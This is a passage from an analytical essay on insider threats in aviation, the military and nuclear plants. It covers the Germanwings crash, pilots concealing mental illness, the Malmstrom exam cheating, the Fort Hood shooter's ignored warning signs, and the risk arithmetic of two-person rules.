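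The return flight left Barcelona at 10:00 local time with 144 passengers and six crew. At 10:30, with the aircraft level at 38,000 feet, the captain handed the radio to the co-pilot and went into the cabin. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot changed the target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest setting an Airbus A320 accepts, and the aircraft descended steadily for ten minutes. Controllers called him eleven times on three frequencies, but he did not reply. The cockpit recorder picked up the buzzer that requests entry, calls from the cabin, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened, and finally violent blows on the door, which was built to keep hijackers out and did not give way. It also recorded the co-pilot's breathing until seconds before the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps at 10:41, killing everyone on board.

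### Why he did not declare his illness

The BEA offered three explanations. The first was the illness itself, because deciding to declare it depends on judgement, which a psychotic depression damages. The investigators could not establish a definite diagnosis because his relatives and private doctors refused to be interviewed, but most of the BEA's experts thought the evidence was consistent with a psychotic depression that began in December 2014.

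Money was the second. He had to pay €60,000 towards his training and had borrowed about €41,000 of it. If he had become permanently unfit to fly in his first five years with the airline, the company's insurance would have made a single payment of €58,799, roughly enough to cover the training but not to replace his salary. He had no other insurance against losing his income, and in an email in December 2014 he wrote that the waiver was making it hard to get any. He had told the truth about his depression in 2009, and the record of it meant he stood to lose more money by declaring it again.

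Finally, he stood to lose a career he had worked towards since he was 20. The BEA pointed out that most pilots fly because they love it and value the status as well as the pay. They may also overestimate their ability to compensate for an illness. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a 2025 review, similarly reports that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about that of their colleagues.

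These explanations call for different remedies. If the illness had destroyed his judgement, better insurance would have made no difference and somebody else would have had to report him. If he was weighing the consequences, insurance might have helped. He apparently sent in two short sick notes and withheld the longest, which suggests that he was at least partly concealing his condition deliberately. He also emailed his psychiatrist that he was taking extra medication, so he knew he was under treatment. But someone can hide an illness competently and still misjudge their situation. The BEA cites the psychologist Edwin Shneidman, who observed that suicidal people often see their choices in all-or-nothing terms, and a pilot thinking that way could see losing his licence as losing everything.

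A person who has decided to crash an aircraft will not report himself, whatever the insurance pays. Any remedy that relied on the pilot's cooperation had to work in the weeks before he decided, when he was still going from doctor to doctor looking for help.

### How many pilots conceal illness

The BEA could only infer one man's motives. Researchers have since used anonymous surveys to find out how common such concealment is.

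The best-known survey is by Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues (2016), in *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts*. Between April and December 2015 they recruited pilots through unions, airlines and advertisements, without collecting any identifying information. Of the 1,848 who completed a standard nine-question depression questionnaire, 233 (12.6 per cent) scored high enough to count as depressed, as did 13.6 per cent of those who had flown a trip in the past month. Seventy-five (4.1 per cent) reported having thoughts in the previous two weeks of hurting themselves or of being better off dead.

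The figure of 12.6 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. Wu and colleagues note that in validation studies the questionnaire correctly identified 88 per cent of depressed people and correctly cleared 88 per cent of the rest. It therefore wrongly flagged 12 per cent of people who were not depressed. If it made errors at the same rate among pilots, and *p* is the share who were really depressed, then

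0.88*p* + 0.12(1 − *p*) = 0.126, so *p* ≈ 0.008.

On that assumption, fewer than 1 pilot in 100 was depressed, and almost all the positive results were false. The assumption may be too harsh, because a questionnaire can produce fewer errors in a healthy workforce than in a group of patients. But it includes questions about tiredness and sleep problems, which night flights cause in healthy people, and three quarters of the pilots reported some tiredness. The question about suicidal thoughts is more direct and less affected by this problem. Pilots also chose whether to take part, and those with a personal interest in the subject may have been more likely to do so. The Aerospace Medical Association welcomed the study but called the existing research on pilots' mental health insufficient (Scarpa, Sventek and colleagues, 2017, *Aerospace medical association letter to the editor*).

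Comparisons with surveys that were not anonymous also suggest that pilots conceal depression. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a 2018 review, reports estimates of depression among airline pilots ranging from 1.9 to 12.6 per cent, and suggests that fear for their careers might explain why pilots admitted to less when researchers could identify them. The studies also used different methods, so the gap is not an exact measure of concealment.

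*Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) is a newer survey that asked directly about concealment. It analysed 1,220 anonymous replies from members of the main French pilots' union, collected in September and October 2022. About 13 per cent had depressive symptoms, and 4.2 per cent scored high enough for what the researchers call a confirmed depressive disorder. About 28 per cent said they did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate, and another 20 per cent did not answer that question. When asked whether they would report symptoms under a procedure that protected their careers, 54 per cent said yes and 15 per cent said no.

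Of the pilots with a confirmed anxiety disorder who answered the question, 68 per cent said they would keep quiet, compared with 27 per cent of those without anxiety. The survey cannot show whether the anxiety or the unwillingness to report came first, since having to hide something may make people anxious. Either way, an examiner who relies on what pilots volunteer will learn least from those the examination is meant to find.

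In a 2022 study of some 3,700 pilots in the United States by William Hoffman and colleagues, more than half said they had avoided health care at some point. *Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety*, a 2026 paper, cites their work as evidence that pilots may put off seeing a doctor because they fear losing their certificates. The result suggests that avoidance is common among pilots. It does not mean that half of American pilots are unfit, because it covers every kind of health care and many of the complaints will have been minor.

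### Medical confidentiality

None of the co-pilot's doctors told the airline or the German aviation authority about his condition, although the BEA believes they probably knew his profession. They had signed him off work and probably assumed he was staying at home.

German law gave the doctors reasons to keep quiet. A doctor who breaks a patient's confidence can go to prison for up to a year and may also face professional sanctions. The criminal code does allow a breach to avert an imminent danger, if the interest it protects clearly outweighs the one it harms. But nobody had defined when a pilot's illness becomes an imminent danger. The BEA surveyed doctors and found that, without such a definition, they report a patient only when the threat is obvious, because they want to keep their patients' trust and are afraid of being sued.

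Canada, Israel and Norway require doctors to report a pilot whose health threatens public safety, even if the pilot objects. The BEA recommended similarly clear rules for Europe, with legal protection for doctors who report in good faith. The Germanwings case strongly supports such rules, because a doctor suspected that the co-pilot was psychotic two weeks before the crash, and one phone call to the authority could have led it to suspend his certificate.

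Concealed illness also contributes to accidents that nobody intends. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* attributes about 5 per cent of fatal US general aviation accidents in 2015 to health problems that the pilot had not reported. General aviation is mostly private flying, often without a second pilot, so the figure is weak evidence about airlines.

The case for secrecy is that people often would not see a doctor without it. In the French survey, 114 pilots had consulted a psychiatrist or psychologist during the previous year, while only 21 had taken a psychological problem to an occupational doctor or medical examiner. If psychiatrists had been required to report their patients, some of the 114 might have gone without treatment or hidden their profession. Nobody would then have known that these pilots were unwell, including the one doctor who could have persuaded them to stop flying.

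The two sides disagree mainly about how many pilots a reporting rule would deter from seeking treatment, and comparing pilots in countries with and without such rules could help settle this. Much also depends on which conditions must be reported. A duty to report every case of depression would affect many pilots who are no danger to anyone, while a duty limited to symptoms such as suspected psychosis would affect very few and would have covered the co-pilot.

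### Making it less costly to report

Some employers have tried to remove the financial penalty. The BEA visited EDF, the French state electricity company, which runs the country's nuclear power stations. EDF requires reactor staff to hold an internal medical certificate, examines them every six months to two years, and offers unfit employees another post on the same pay. Its doctors told the BEA that staff felt free to report sickness, and said they were confident they would hear about it. The French railway company, SNCF, also offers unfit train drivers other work, but sometimes for less money, and its managers said that drivers worried about the examinations.

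The contrast fits the idea that money matters, but both accounts come from the employers, who do not know about the illnesses that staff hide. EDF is also a large company with many jobs that don't involve running a reactor. A small airline may have little to offer a pilot who can't fly, and a desk job would not replace what many pilots value about flying. The BEA recommended that European regulators make airlines reduce the financial risk of losing a licence, for instance through better insurance.

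Regulators can also let more pilots keep flying while they are treated. Australia has allowed pilots to take antidepressants under supervision since 1987, and Canada, Britain and the United States later introduced similar schemes. The argument for these schemes rests partly on what 1,200 pilots told an American medical advice service between 1992 and 1997, after their doctors had diagnosed depression and recommended medication. About 60 per cent said they would refuse the drugs and keep flying, 15 per cent planned to take them secretly, and 25 per cent intended to take sick leave and get treatment. Pilots who seek advice may not be typical, but these answers suggest that a ban on antidepressants kept many depressed pilots flying without treatment.

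An Australian study compared the safety records of 481 pilots and other certificate holders who took antidepressants between 1993 and 2004 with those of a similar group who did not. The first group had 18 accidents and 113 lesser incidents, and the second had 15 accidents and 131 incidents. The differences were not statistically significant, but with so few accidents the study could easily have missed a modest increase in risk. It also covered only people whom the authorities knew about. Still, it is among the few measurements of any remedy in this area, and it found no sign of serious harm. A scheme that lets pilots fly while taking antidepressants would not have let the co-pilot fly in March 2015, because international guidance excludes anyone with psychotic symptoms or suicidal thoughts. It might have made him more willing to declare his illness in December.

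Peer support is a third approach. Pilots who volunteer as counsellors talk confidentially to colleagues and help them find treatment and return to work. In Germany the Mayday Foundation has done this since 1994, with about 300 volunteers who help 300 to 400 pilots a year. Germanwings pilots could use it, but the BEA found no record that the co-pilot did. The BEA also could not get reliable data on how well such programmes work, partly because confidentiality limits what they record. A programme also has to decide whether to report a pilot who seems dangerous and refuses to stop flying. Some pilots will stop calling if it reports such people, but it may leave a dangerous pilot at work if it doesn't.

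The European Union made peer support compulsory in Regulation 2018/1042, which took effect in February 2021 after a delay during the pandemic. Airlines must give their pilots access to a support programme and have each pilot's psychological fitness assessed before the pilot starts flying passengers for them. Like any check at the point of entry, the assessment cannot detect an illness that begins later. The co-pilot passed Lufthansa's selection tests four months before his first depression began.

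The US FAA set up an advisory committee in late 2023, shortly after an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot tried to shut down the engines of an airliner in flight and told police he was having a nervous breakdown. The committee found that about 20 per cent of the pilots and air traffic controllers who report a mental health diagnosis are initially refused a certificate, but only about 0.1 per cent are refused permanently, according to Up in the Sky's *Grote doorbraak voor mentale gezondheid van piloten* (2026), an article on a Dutch aviation news site. The delay probably discourages more pilots from reporting than the risk of permanent refusal does. The main US pilots' union says that a pilot can wait more than a year for permission to fly on antidepressants, and the FAA's psychiatric review alone takes about 150 to 180 days.

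The Mental Health in Aviation Act, which is before Congress, would carry out the committee's 24 recommendations and, according to AIN's *Senate Committee Advances Aviation Mental Health Bill* (2026), pay for more medical examiners and reducing the backlog. The House of Representatives passed its version in September 2025, according to the Office of Senator Moran (2025). The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 24 September 2026, but the House still had to approve it, according to KSL's *Senate approves mental health legislation for pilots, air traffic controllers*. The FAA has meanwhile shortened its waiting periods. Pilots could previously lose up to three months of flying after a change in antidepressant dose. Since 18 November 2026, those who already have permission to take the drug can return after 30 days if they are stable. The wait after stopping the medication fell from 90 days to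 60. It is too early to know whether more pilots will come forward, but researchers could find out by repeating the anonymous surveys in a few years to see whether fewer pilots say they hide symptoms.

### Exam cheating at Malmstrom

People also hide gaps in their competence, and an employer can give them a reason to. In January 2014 the US Air Force revealed that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers to a monthly exam, some by text message. Investigators discovered the cheating while looking into illegal drugs. By the end of the month the Air Force had suspended 92 launch officers, about half of those at the base, for cheating or for knowing about it and saying nothing.

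Most of the Air Force's launch officers could probably have reached the 90 per cent pass mark without cheating, since nearly all of them passed when they had to sit a new exam. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, concluded after talking to officers that those who cheated had done so to get 100 per cent, because commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote. A score of 93 showed that an officer was competent, but it hurt his career.

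The exam existed partly to show commanders what their officers did not know. Once promotion depended on a perfect score, an honest mistake hurt an officer's prospects, much as an honest answer about depression hurts a pilot's. The officers were not ill, which makes the effect of the incentive easier to see than in the Germanwings case. The Air Force had also screened and certified them under its personnel reliability programme, and individual bad character alone would not explain cheating by half a base.

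The Air Force removed nine commanders at the base, and the head of the missile wing resigned. The Air Force then made the exam pass/fail. This took away the reward for a perfect score, but an officer who expects to fail still has a reason to cheat.

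## Colleagues who notice warning signs and whether they report them

People often find it harder to hide something from their co-workers than from a doctor or an employer. At Malmstrom, the Air Force suspended some officers who had not cheated but knew who had. Behavioural observation is meant to use such knowledge by having supervisors and co-workers watch one another for worrying changes and report them to someone with the power to act. It can stop an insider only if the insider shows some sign, a colleague reports it, and whoever receives the report acts on it.

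### How observation works

At American nuclear power plants, everyone with unescorted access observes others and is observed in turn. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to train these people to recognise drug and alcohol use, fatigue, and behaviour that could point to a threat to the plant. A worker with a concern tells a supervisor or another manager, who must pass it on to the plant's reviewing official. The official decides whether the person reported keeps their access or loses it temporarily or permanently. Bunn and Sagan give a wider list of signs that such programmes look for, including resentment of the employer, trouble at home, and changes in political allegiance.

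Members of nuclear weapons units have a similar duty to report. The certifying official can suspend someone on doubt alone, so a colleague can in principle raise a concern without making an accusation.

Most signs have several possible explanations. Slurred speech and confusion may mean someone is drunk, or that a diabetic has low blood sugar. An employee who opens files unrelated to their job may be stealing them or only curious about the rest of the organisation. Colleagues therefore do best to report what they saw and leave the explanation to someone who can check it.

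### What computer saboteurs had in common

The most quoted evidence that insiders show warning signs comes from computer sabotage. The U.S. Secret Service and the CERT Coordination Center, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, collected about 150 insider incidents that took place in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. Their *Insider Threat Study* covers 49 of them in which the insider mainly wanted to damage an organisation or a person. In one, a company told its graphic artist that it planned to suspend him for absenteeism. Later that day he logged in from outside, deleted information and altered the company's website. The researchers read court and investigation records, interviewed investigators and company representatives, and traced each case back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea.

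An event or series of events triggered the attack in 92 per cent of the cases. The most common trigger was dismissal, at 47 per cent, followed by a dispute with the employer and by demotion or transfer. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent of the cases. When they attacked, 59 per cent of the insiders no longer worked for the organisation.

Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, looked for a common pattern in 30 of the 49 cases, chosen because their files held enough information. Before the attack, 29 of the 30 insiders had behaved in ways that worried supervisors or co-workers. This behaviour included drug use and aggression, but also lateness, mood swings, poor work, breaches of the dress code and poor hygiene.

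The figure for the full set of 49 cases is lower. In 80 per cent of them the insider had drawn concern from somebody, and in 97 per cent of those it was somebody at work, or about 78 per cent overall. The choice of cases probably explains part of the gap, because colleagues are likely to have had a lot to say in the well-documented ones. Moore and colleagues also write that employers often ignored the signs. Yet in the larger study the behaviour had consequences in 74 per cent of the cases where somebody had noticed it, so many employers did respond. Moore and colleagues count reprimands, suspensions and demotions among the stressful events that preceded the attacks, so some employers may have caused the grievance by punishing a difficult employee.

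All these people had attacked someone, which limits what the percentages can tell an employer. The value of a sign depends on how often harmless people show it too:

strength of a sign = share of saboteurs who show it ÷ share of other employees who show it

Of the saboteurs studied, 97% had worried a colleague. The strength of this warning sign depends on how many ordinary employees had also worried one, which nobody measured because the researchers did not study employees who had not committed sabotage. If the share were 1 in 100, the sign would multiply the odds that someone was a saboteur by 97 and be well worth following up. If it were half, the sign would only double the odds. The true share may be closer to half than to 1 in 100, since the list of worrying behaviour includes lateness and poor work. The same problem applies to a bad event at work, since employers dismiss people every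 day and very few of them respond by wiping a database.

Moore and colleagues say that nobody can confidently generalise from these cases. The researchers knew of the cases only because they had reached the press, the courts or the Secret Service. Nearly two thirds came from information and telecommunications companies, and none from an airline or a nuclear plant. Cappelli, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, add that people raised outside the United States may not show the same patterns.

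In 31 per cent of the 49 cases, somebody else knew something about the insider's plans, intentions or activities, and in about two thirds of those a co-worker did. So in roughly a fifth of the cases, a colleague had information much more specific than lateness. Few harmless employees tell a colleague that they plan to damage the company, so such a remark is a far stronger warning sign than a bad temper.

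### Nidal Hasan

On 5 November 2009, Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a base in Texas. Published counts of the wounded range from 29 to 43. A military court convicted him in 2013. His colleagues had noticed alarming behaviour two years before the shooting, and several had reported it.

*A Ticking Time Bomb* (Lieberman and Collins, 2011) reports the findings of a Senate committee's inquiry into the case. Hasan trained at Walter Reed, the Army's hospital in Washington, until 2007, and then began a fellowship at the military's medical university. He was supposed to discuss a psychiatric subject in his last presentation at Walter Reed, but he presented mostly verses from the Koran and warned that Muslims in the American military might kill fellow soldiers. In August 2007 he gave a talk to his new class on whether the war on terror was a war on Islam.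 His classmates, also officers, protested so strongly that the instructor stopped him after two minutes. Colleagues heard him justify suicide bombing, and he told several that his religion took precedence over the Constitution. An instructor and a colleague each described him as a "ticking time bomb".

He was also bad at his job. His supervisors ranked him in the bottom quarter of his group and put him on probation, and he sometimes could not be found when he was the doctor on call. The officer who had arranged his posting to Fort Hood told a colleague there, "you're getting our worst." But his annual evaluation for 2007–2008 described him as one of the better fellows and praised his work on Islam as useful to military strategy. The next year's evaluation gave him a pass on all seven Army values and all fifteen leadership attributes, and criticized him only for not taking a fitness test.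 The Army promoted him to major in May 2009.

The political scientist Amy Zegart explained how this happened in *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion from the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation. The evaluation form was largely yes-or-no boxes and left officers no room to record a warning unless they wanted to block a promotion. Commanders kept franker files of their own, but threw them away when the person moved to another post. The Army also had only 83 per cent of the medical officers it needed, and was especially short of psychiatrists while it was fighting two wars. One official told Zegart that anyone who suggested holding an officer back would have looked stupid.

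Bunn and Sagan add that removing an officer took a lot of time and trouble, whereas a transfer immediately solved the problem for the people he was leaving. When a poor performer was given a good report so that another command would take him, officers said he was "packaged for export". Some of Hasan's superiors explained his posting more kindly, saying that a large base had plenty of psychiatrists to keep an eye on him. They may have meant it, but apart from private remarks, the psychiatrists at Fort Hood had only a record that praised him.

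The same record misled the FBI. Almost a year before the shooting, an FBI-led task force in San Diego learned that Hasan had emailed Anwar al-Awlaki, a radical American cleric in Yemen. According to Zegart, Hasan asked whether a Muslim soldier who killed his comrades would be a martyr. San Diego sent the matter to the Washington task force in January 2009. Seven weeks later, Washington gave it to a Defense Department investigator whose agency dealt mainly with fraud and waste. He began on the last day allowed and finished in four hours. He read the evaluations and decided the emails were research. He interviewed nobody, partly because questions might expose the al-Awlaki investigation and partly because they might damage Hasan's career. The San Diego agents thought the review was inadequate but did not take their complaint to headquarters. Each office believed the other was watching for more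 emails, but neither was. Zegart counts eighteen messages between the two men.

Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Nobody knows how many other officers in those years voiced extreme opinions and never hurt anyone, so Hasan's superiors could not have known that he would kill. But his work alone gave them grounds to remove him, and an honest evaluation would also have given the FBI's investigator a reason to ask more questions. Togo West, who helped lead the Defense Department's own review, told Congress that the military cannot guard against threats unless the people responsible for evaluations write them honestly, according to the U.S. Army's *Evaluations matter, Fort Hood panel says*.

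### Sharif Mobley

Between 2002 and 2008 Sharif Mobley did maintenance and carried supplies at five American nuclear power plants, including Peach Bottom and Three Mile Island. He could move around without an escort except in the vital areas, which contain the equipment that matters most for safety. Authorities in Yemen arrested him there in March 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. They also accused him of shooting a guard while trying to escape.

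The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then investigated Mobley's time at the plants. According to Bunn and Sagan, who rely on press accounts of its report, he had called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels" and told members of his union, "We are brothers in the union, but if a holy war comes, look out." The rules already required workers to report suspicious behaviour by colleagues, but apparently none of the union members reported these remarks.

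The case is evidence of a gap in reporting, but nothing in this account suggests that Mobley tried to damage a plant. His remarks became public only after his arrest, which made them sound much worse. Someone who heard his holy war remark in a canteen could have taken it for a bad joke. He also moved between five sites, so each group of co-workers may have heard only a few of his remarks.

Better training in recognising warning signs would probably have changed little in either case, because the people around both men had heard what they said. Mobley's colleagues did not report it, while Hasan's reported it to superiors who did nothing.

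### Why people stay silent

Bunn and Sagan cite research for the Defense Department which suggests that colleagues consistently under-report signs of insider trouble. In one of these studies, from 2003, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that people with security clearances were willing to report a colleague who plainly endangered secrets, for instance by giving documents to an unauthorized person. They were much less willing to report drinking, debts or emotional problems, the everyday troubles that fill most lists of warning signs, because they did not see what these had to do with security.

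Later work in the same field gives several reasons why people don't report colleagues. Many learn as children not to inform on others, and feel loyal to those they work with. They worry that a colleague will lose their job because of a report, or that the colleague or a manager will take revenge. Often they don't know what they are supposed to report, whom to tell or what will happen next. Not knowing what happens next probably matters a great deal, because someone who thinks a report leads straight to dismissal will speak up only when almost certain something is wrong.

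Supervisors must also weigh the effort of acting. An official told Zegart that managers spend half their time on the 3 per cent of staff who should not be there. At Walter Reed, acting against Hasan would have taken months of procedure and might have left his post empty. Saying nothing was much easier for his superiors because he was about to leave.

People also assume that somebody else will act. When a whole class hears the same alarming talk, each student can reasonably assume that the instructor will deal with it. The two FBI task forces were staffed by professional investigators, yet each assumed that the other would deal with Hasan's later emails.

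Officers may have kept quiet about Hasan for fear of a discrimination complaint, but this is harder to establish. One officer who had reported him believed that this fear, and "political correctness", had held others back. Lieberman and Collins shared the concern. None of Hasan's superiors gave it as a reason. They said that his views were understandable or fell within academic freedom, or that his projects helped colleagues to understand Islam. Someone who had kept quiet out of fear might not admit it, but the shortage of psychiatrists and the difficulty of removing an officer are enough to explain most of what happened.

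The fear is reasonable, because colleagues who treated religious devotion as a warning sign would report many harmless Muslims. Lieberman and Collins regard support for violence as a concern, but not devout belief. Hasan's colleagues could have reported his defence of suicide bombing without mentioning how devout he was.

### The critical-path model

Eric Shaw, a psychologist, and Laura Sellers proposed in 2015 that insiders usually reach a hostile act through a series of steps they called the critical path. It begins with a predisposition, such as a serious personality problem or a history of breaking rules. Stress follows, perhaps from a divorce, a debt or a missed promotion. The person then behaves in ways that worry others. Finally, the employer responds badly, either by ignoring the behaviour or by punishing it in a way that makes the person angrier. The more of these a person accumulates,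 the greater the risk. Shaw had earlier advised Moore and colleagues, whose account of computer sabotage has much the same elements, so neither account is independent evidence for the other.

Some evidence supports the model. More than 200 Americans have been convicted as spies since the Second World War, and all but one seem to have joined the government without meaning to spy. That fits a process that develops on the job. The model also includes the employer's response, which is the part an employer can most easily change.

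Whether the model can predict harm is much more doubtful. Shaw and Sellers drew on the histories of people who had done harm, so the model, like the sabotage study, doesn't show how many people with similar histories did none. Plenty of honest employees have a difficult temperament, go through a divorce, argue with the boss and get a clumsy reprimand. Over 20 million people held clearances in the period when those 200 spied, so even a good model would run into the false-alarm problem that limits the polygraph. Some insiders plan for years and others act within hours of a bad meeting, and researchers who value the model accept that nobody has yet shown that any model can predict when a given person will act.

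Colleagues may also see no warning signs. The Germanwings co-pilot's doctors had seen some, but pilots who had flown with him in the months before the crash told French investigators that nothing about his behaviour had worried them.

To test the model fairly, researchers would have to record these factors across a large workforce before anyone knew who would do harm, then wait to see who did. Espionage and sabotage are so rare that this would take hundreds of thousands of people and many years, though researchers could begin with fraud or theft, which are more common. Until then, the model is more useful for deciding how to handle someone who is already causing concern. A manager who is about to dismiss a resentful system administrator can treat him decently and close his accounts before telling him, without estimating how likely he is to attack.

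### The harm of reporting too much

A whistleblower can look very like a saboteur. Someone who believes their employer is hiding a safety problem may argue with managers, collect documents, complain to colleagues and receive a poor evaluation. Managers can use a reporting scheme to silence such a person. Some American commanders sent service members for psychiatric evaluation after they had complained, and in 1992 Congress passed a law to restrict the practice. A scheme is safer if the person who judges the report does not work for the manager the employee has criticised.

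Honest reports can also do harm. An employee who learns that a colleague reported them for a mood or a remark may develop the resentment that the colleague was worried about. Bunn and Sagan observe that disgruntled employees are also less likely to report odd behaviour in others, so a reporting scheme that makes people feel spied on may end up receiving fewer reports.

Others hide their problems, as many pilots do. Officials refuse or withdraw a security clearance for purely psychological reasons in only about 5 cases in 100,000, yet some people avoid treatment or lie about it on their forms. Their fear is much greater than the risk, and employers could reduce it with little effort by telling staff how rarely anyone is denied a clearance or loses one for these reasons.

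Too little suspicion is also a risk. Moore and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which managers who trust their staff watch them less, discover fewer problems as a result, and come to trust them even more. How readily colleagues should report therefore depends largely on what the employer does first with a report. If the employer starts with a private conversation or an offer of help, as in the peer support schemes for pilots, a mistaken report does little harm and people can speak up early. If the employer starts with a suspension that stays on someone's record, colleagues have good reason to wait until they are sure.

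### Which reporting designs researchers have tested

Employers have much more advice than evidence about how to design a reporting scheme. After the 2003 study, researchers at the Defense Personnel Security Research Center drew up a clearer list of behaviour obviously connected to espionage or security, so that people would not feel they were being asked to report a colleague's private troubles. Bunn and Sagan wrote in 2014 that the Defense Department was using the improved system. This shows that officials found it practical, but not that it brought in more or better reports.

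In surveys, employees who feel safe speaking up at work are more likely to say that they have reported unethical conduct they saw. Feeling safe may encourage reports, or well-run organisations may have both. Specialists also recommend that employers explain what happens after a report, avoid punishing people as a first step and stress that a report can get a colleague help. These measures sensibly address the reasons people give for staying silent, but there seems to be no controlled trial of them in a nuclear plant or a military unit. Moore and colleagues admitted that their cases had taught them far more about what employers should not do than about what works.

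Bunn and Sagan urge nuclear managers to ask how they could test whether staff report problems. One way would be to adapt the fake phishing emails that some companies send their own employees. A volunteer could make an agreed remark or break an agreed rule at several sites, some using the old reporting scheme and some a new one, and managers could count how many reports reached the right official and how quickly. Staff might resent the deception, so managers would have to tell them in advance that such tests take place. These tests would reveal silence like that of Mobley's colleagues. To find failures like the one at Walter Reed, managers would have to trace what each recipient did with reports that staff had already made.

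## Two-person rules and the separation of duties

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for a dangerous task, each able to detect and stop a wrong act by the other. Unlike a reporting scheme, which depends on somebody raising a concern beforehand, it also works when nobody has noticed a warning sign.

### What the second person must be able to do

Under a two-person rule, the second person must be present, understand the task, be able to stop it, and be independent of the first. Leonid Smirnov stole uranium from the Luch facility when his colleagues were out of the room. The Germanwings captain knew that something was badly wrong with his flight but could not get through the cockpit door. Two of Indira Gandhi's guards conspired to kill her, so neither acted as a check on the other. It is harder to notice when the second person doesn't understand the task. A guard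 can watch a technician work on a warhead without knowing which connection is wrong. The US armed services therefore expect both members of a team to know the task well enough to spot an incorrect step.

A two-person rule is strongest when the task cannot be done unless both people agree to act. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, at switches too far apart for one person to reach, so an officer who objects only has to do nothing. In other workplaces, the second person has to intervene. One person in a maintenance bay can do damage with ordinary tools unless the other notices and stops them. In an airliner, either pilot can fly alone, and the other may have to take the controls by force.

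A two-person rule needs enough staff. Matthew Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) notes that organisations routinely apply the rule when handling nuclear weapons, and that Russia's weapons guards work in threes. A small guard force may not have enough people to pair everyone whose job would let them cause a catastrophe alone.

### Aviation's 1% rule

Aviation doctors have estimated how much a second pilot adds to safety, and they use the figure to set the highest risk of falling ill in flight at which a pilot may keep flying. The BEA describes the calculation, which comes from a manual by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel. It starts from an acceptable rate of one accident in 10 million flying hours and works back to the risk allowed for one pilot.

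| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk per flying hour | | 1 in 10 million |
| Share allowed for the failure of one system, such as the pilot | ÷ 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| Share of that allowed for one cause, such as illness | ÷ 10 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Illness is dangerous only in critical phases, at most a tenth of the flight | × 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| The second pilot fails to take over at most 1 time in 100 | × 100 | 1 in 1 million |
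| A year has 8,760 hours, rounded up to 10,000 | × 10,000 | 1 in 100 a year |

The two divisions share out the accident risk among its possible causes. The multiplications then raise the limit, because most illnesses in flight do not lead to a crash. A pilot with a heart condition, for example, may therefore keep flying with another pilot if the chance of sudden incapacity is no more than 1 per cent a year.

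Only some European countries use the rule, and other specialists have suggested limits of 2 per cent or more. The allowance for the second pilot is cautious, since in simulator studies the second pilot failed to take over only 0.25 per cent of the time. Using that figure in the calculation would raise the limit to 4 per cent. The main practical difficulty is that doctors often have no reliable risk figures for uncommon conditions.

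The factor of 100 works only if the pilot collapses and a colleague is free to take over. A pilot who intends to crash can resist the colleague or wait until the colleague has left the cockpit. The BEA's investigators therefore dropped the factor for deliberate acts, which lowers the limit from 1 per cent a year to 0.01 per cent a year, or 1 pilot in 10,000.

The same reasoning undermines two of the other steps. The Germanwings co-pilot began his descent during level flight at 38,000 feet, which is not a critical phase. Without the factor of 10 for critical phases, the limit falls to 1 in 100,000. The last step assumes that a pilot may fall ill at any hour of the year, even asleep at home. A pilot who means to crash an airliner can only do so at work, and European rules allow at most 900 flying hours a year. Using 900 hours instead of 10,000 lowers the limit to about 1 in a million.

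These limits cannot guide a medical examination, because no doctor can tell whether a particular patient's risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. But they show how much of the tolerance for illness depends on having a second pilot who can take over.

### How much safer a pair is

The second person may also be the one who intends harm. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 would do harm if given the chance, and a partner stops 90 per cent of attempts. The risk from someone working alone is then 10 in 100,000.

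One might expect a pair to be dangerous only if both members are, which would happen 1 time in 100 million (1 in 10,000 multiplied by 1 in 10,000). But this would be right only if an honest partner stopped every attempt. If partners sometimes fail, one bad member is enough, and either of the two could be that member:

2 × 1/10,000 × 0.1 = 2 in 100,000.

The pair is five times safer than one person, a large gain but far short of the 10,000-fold gain in the naive calculation. If the partner stopped only half of the attempts, the pair would be as dangerous as one person alone. If the partner stopped fewer than half, the rule would add risk, because it gives a second person access they would not otherwise have. Where both people would have worked in the room anyway, the rule gives no one extra access, so any vigilance reduces the risk.

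The calculation also assumes that the two are independent. Colleagues may share a grievance, a political cause or a friend who recruits them both. Statisticians describe such a link with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the partners are unrelated and 1 when they are always alike. If *p* is the chance that each person would do harm, the chance that both would is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *r* at 0.1, the chance that both members are dangerous is about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times higher than for unrelated partners. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that when one member is dangerous, the other is too about 1 time in 10, compared with 1 in 10,000 for an unrelated partner. The table gives the overall risk if nobody stops a pair who are both dangerous.

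| Attempts that an honest partner stops | Risk per 100,000, unrelated partners | Risk per 100,000, *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 | 10 |
| 90 per cent | 2 | 2.8 |
| 99 per cent | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Training partners to stop 99 per cent of attempts instead of 90 per cent cuts the risk tenfold if the partners are independent, but by little more than half if they are correlated. Once partners are vigilant, an employer gains more from pairing people who have little in common than from training them further.

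The inputs to this example are invented. Simulator studies have measured how well one pilot takes over when the other stops moving, but there is no comparable measurement of how well a pilot stops a colleague who has planned around them. A witness would also deter some insiders, which would lower the risk for pairs without appearing in any count of attempts.

### When extra guards reduce security

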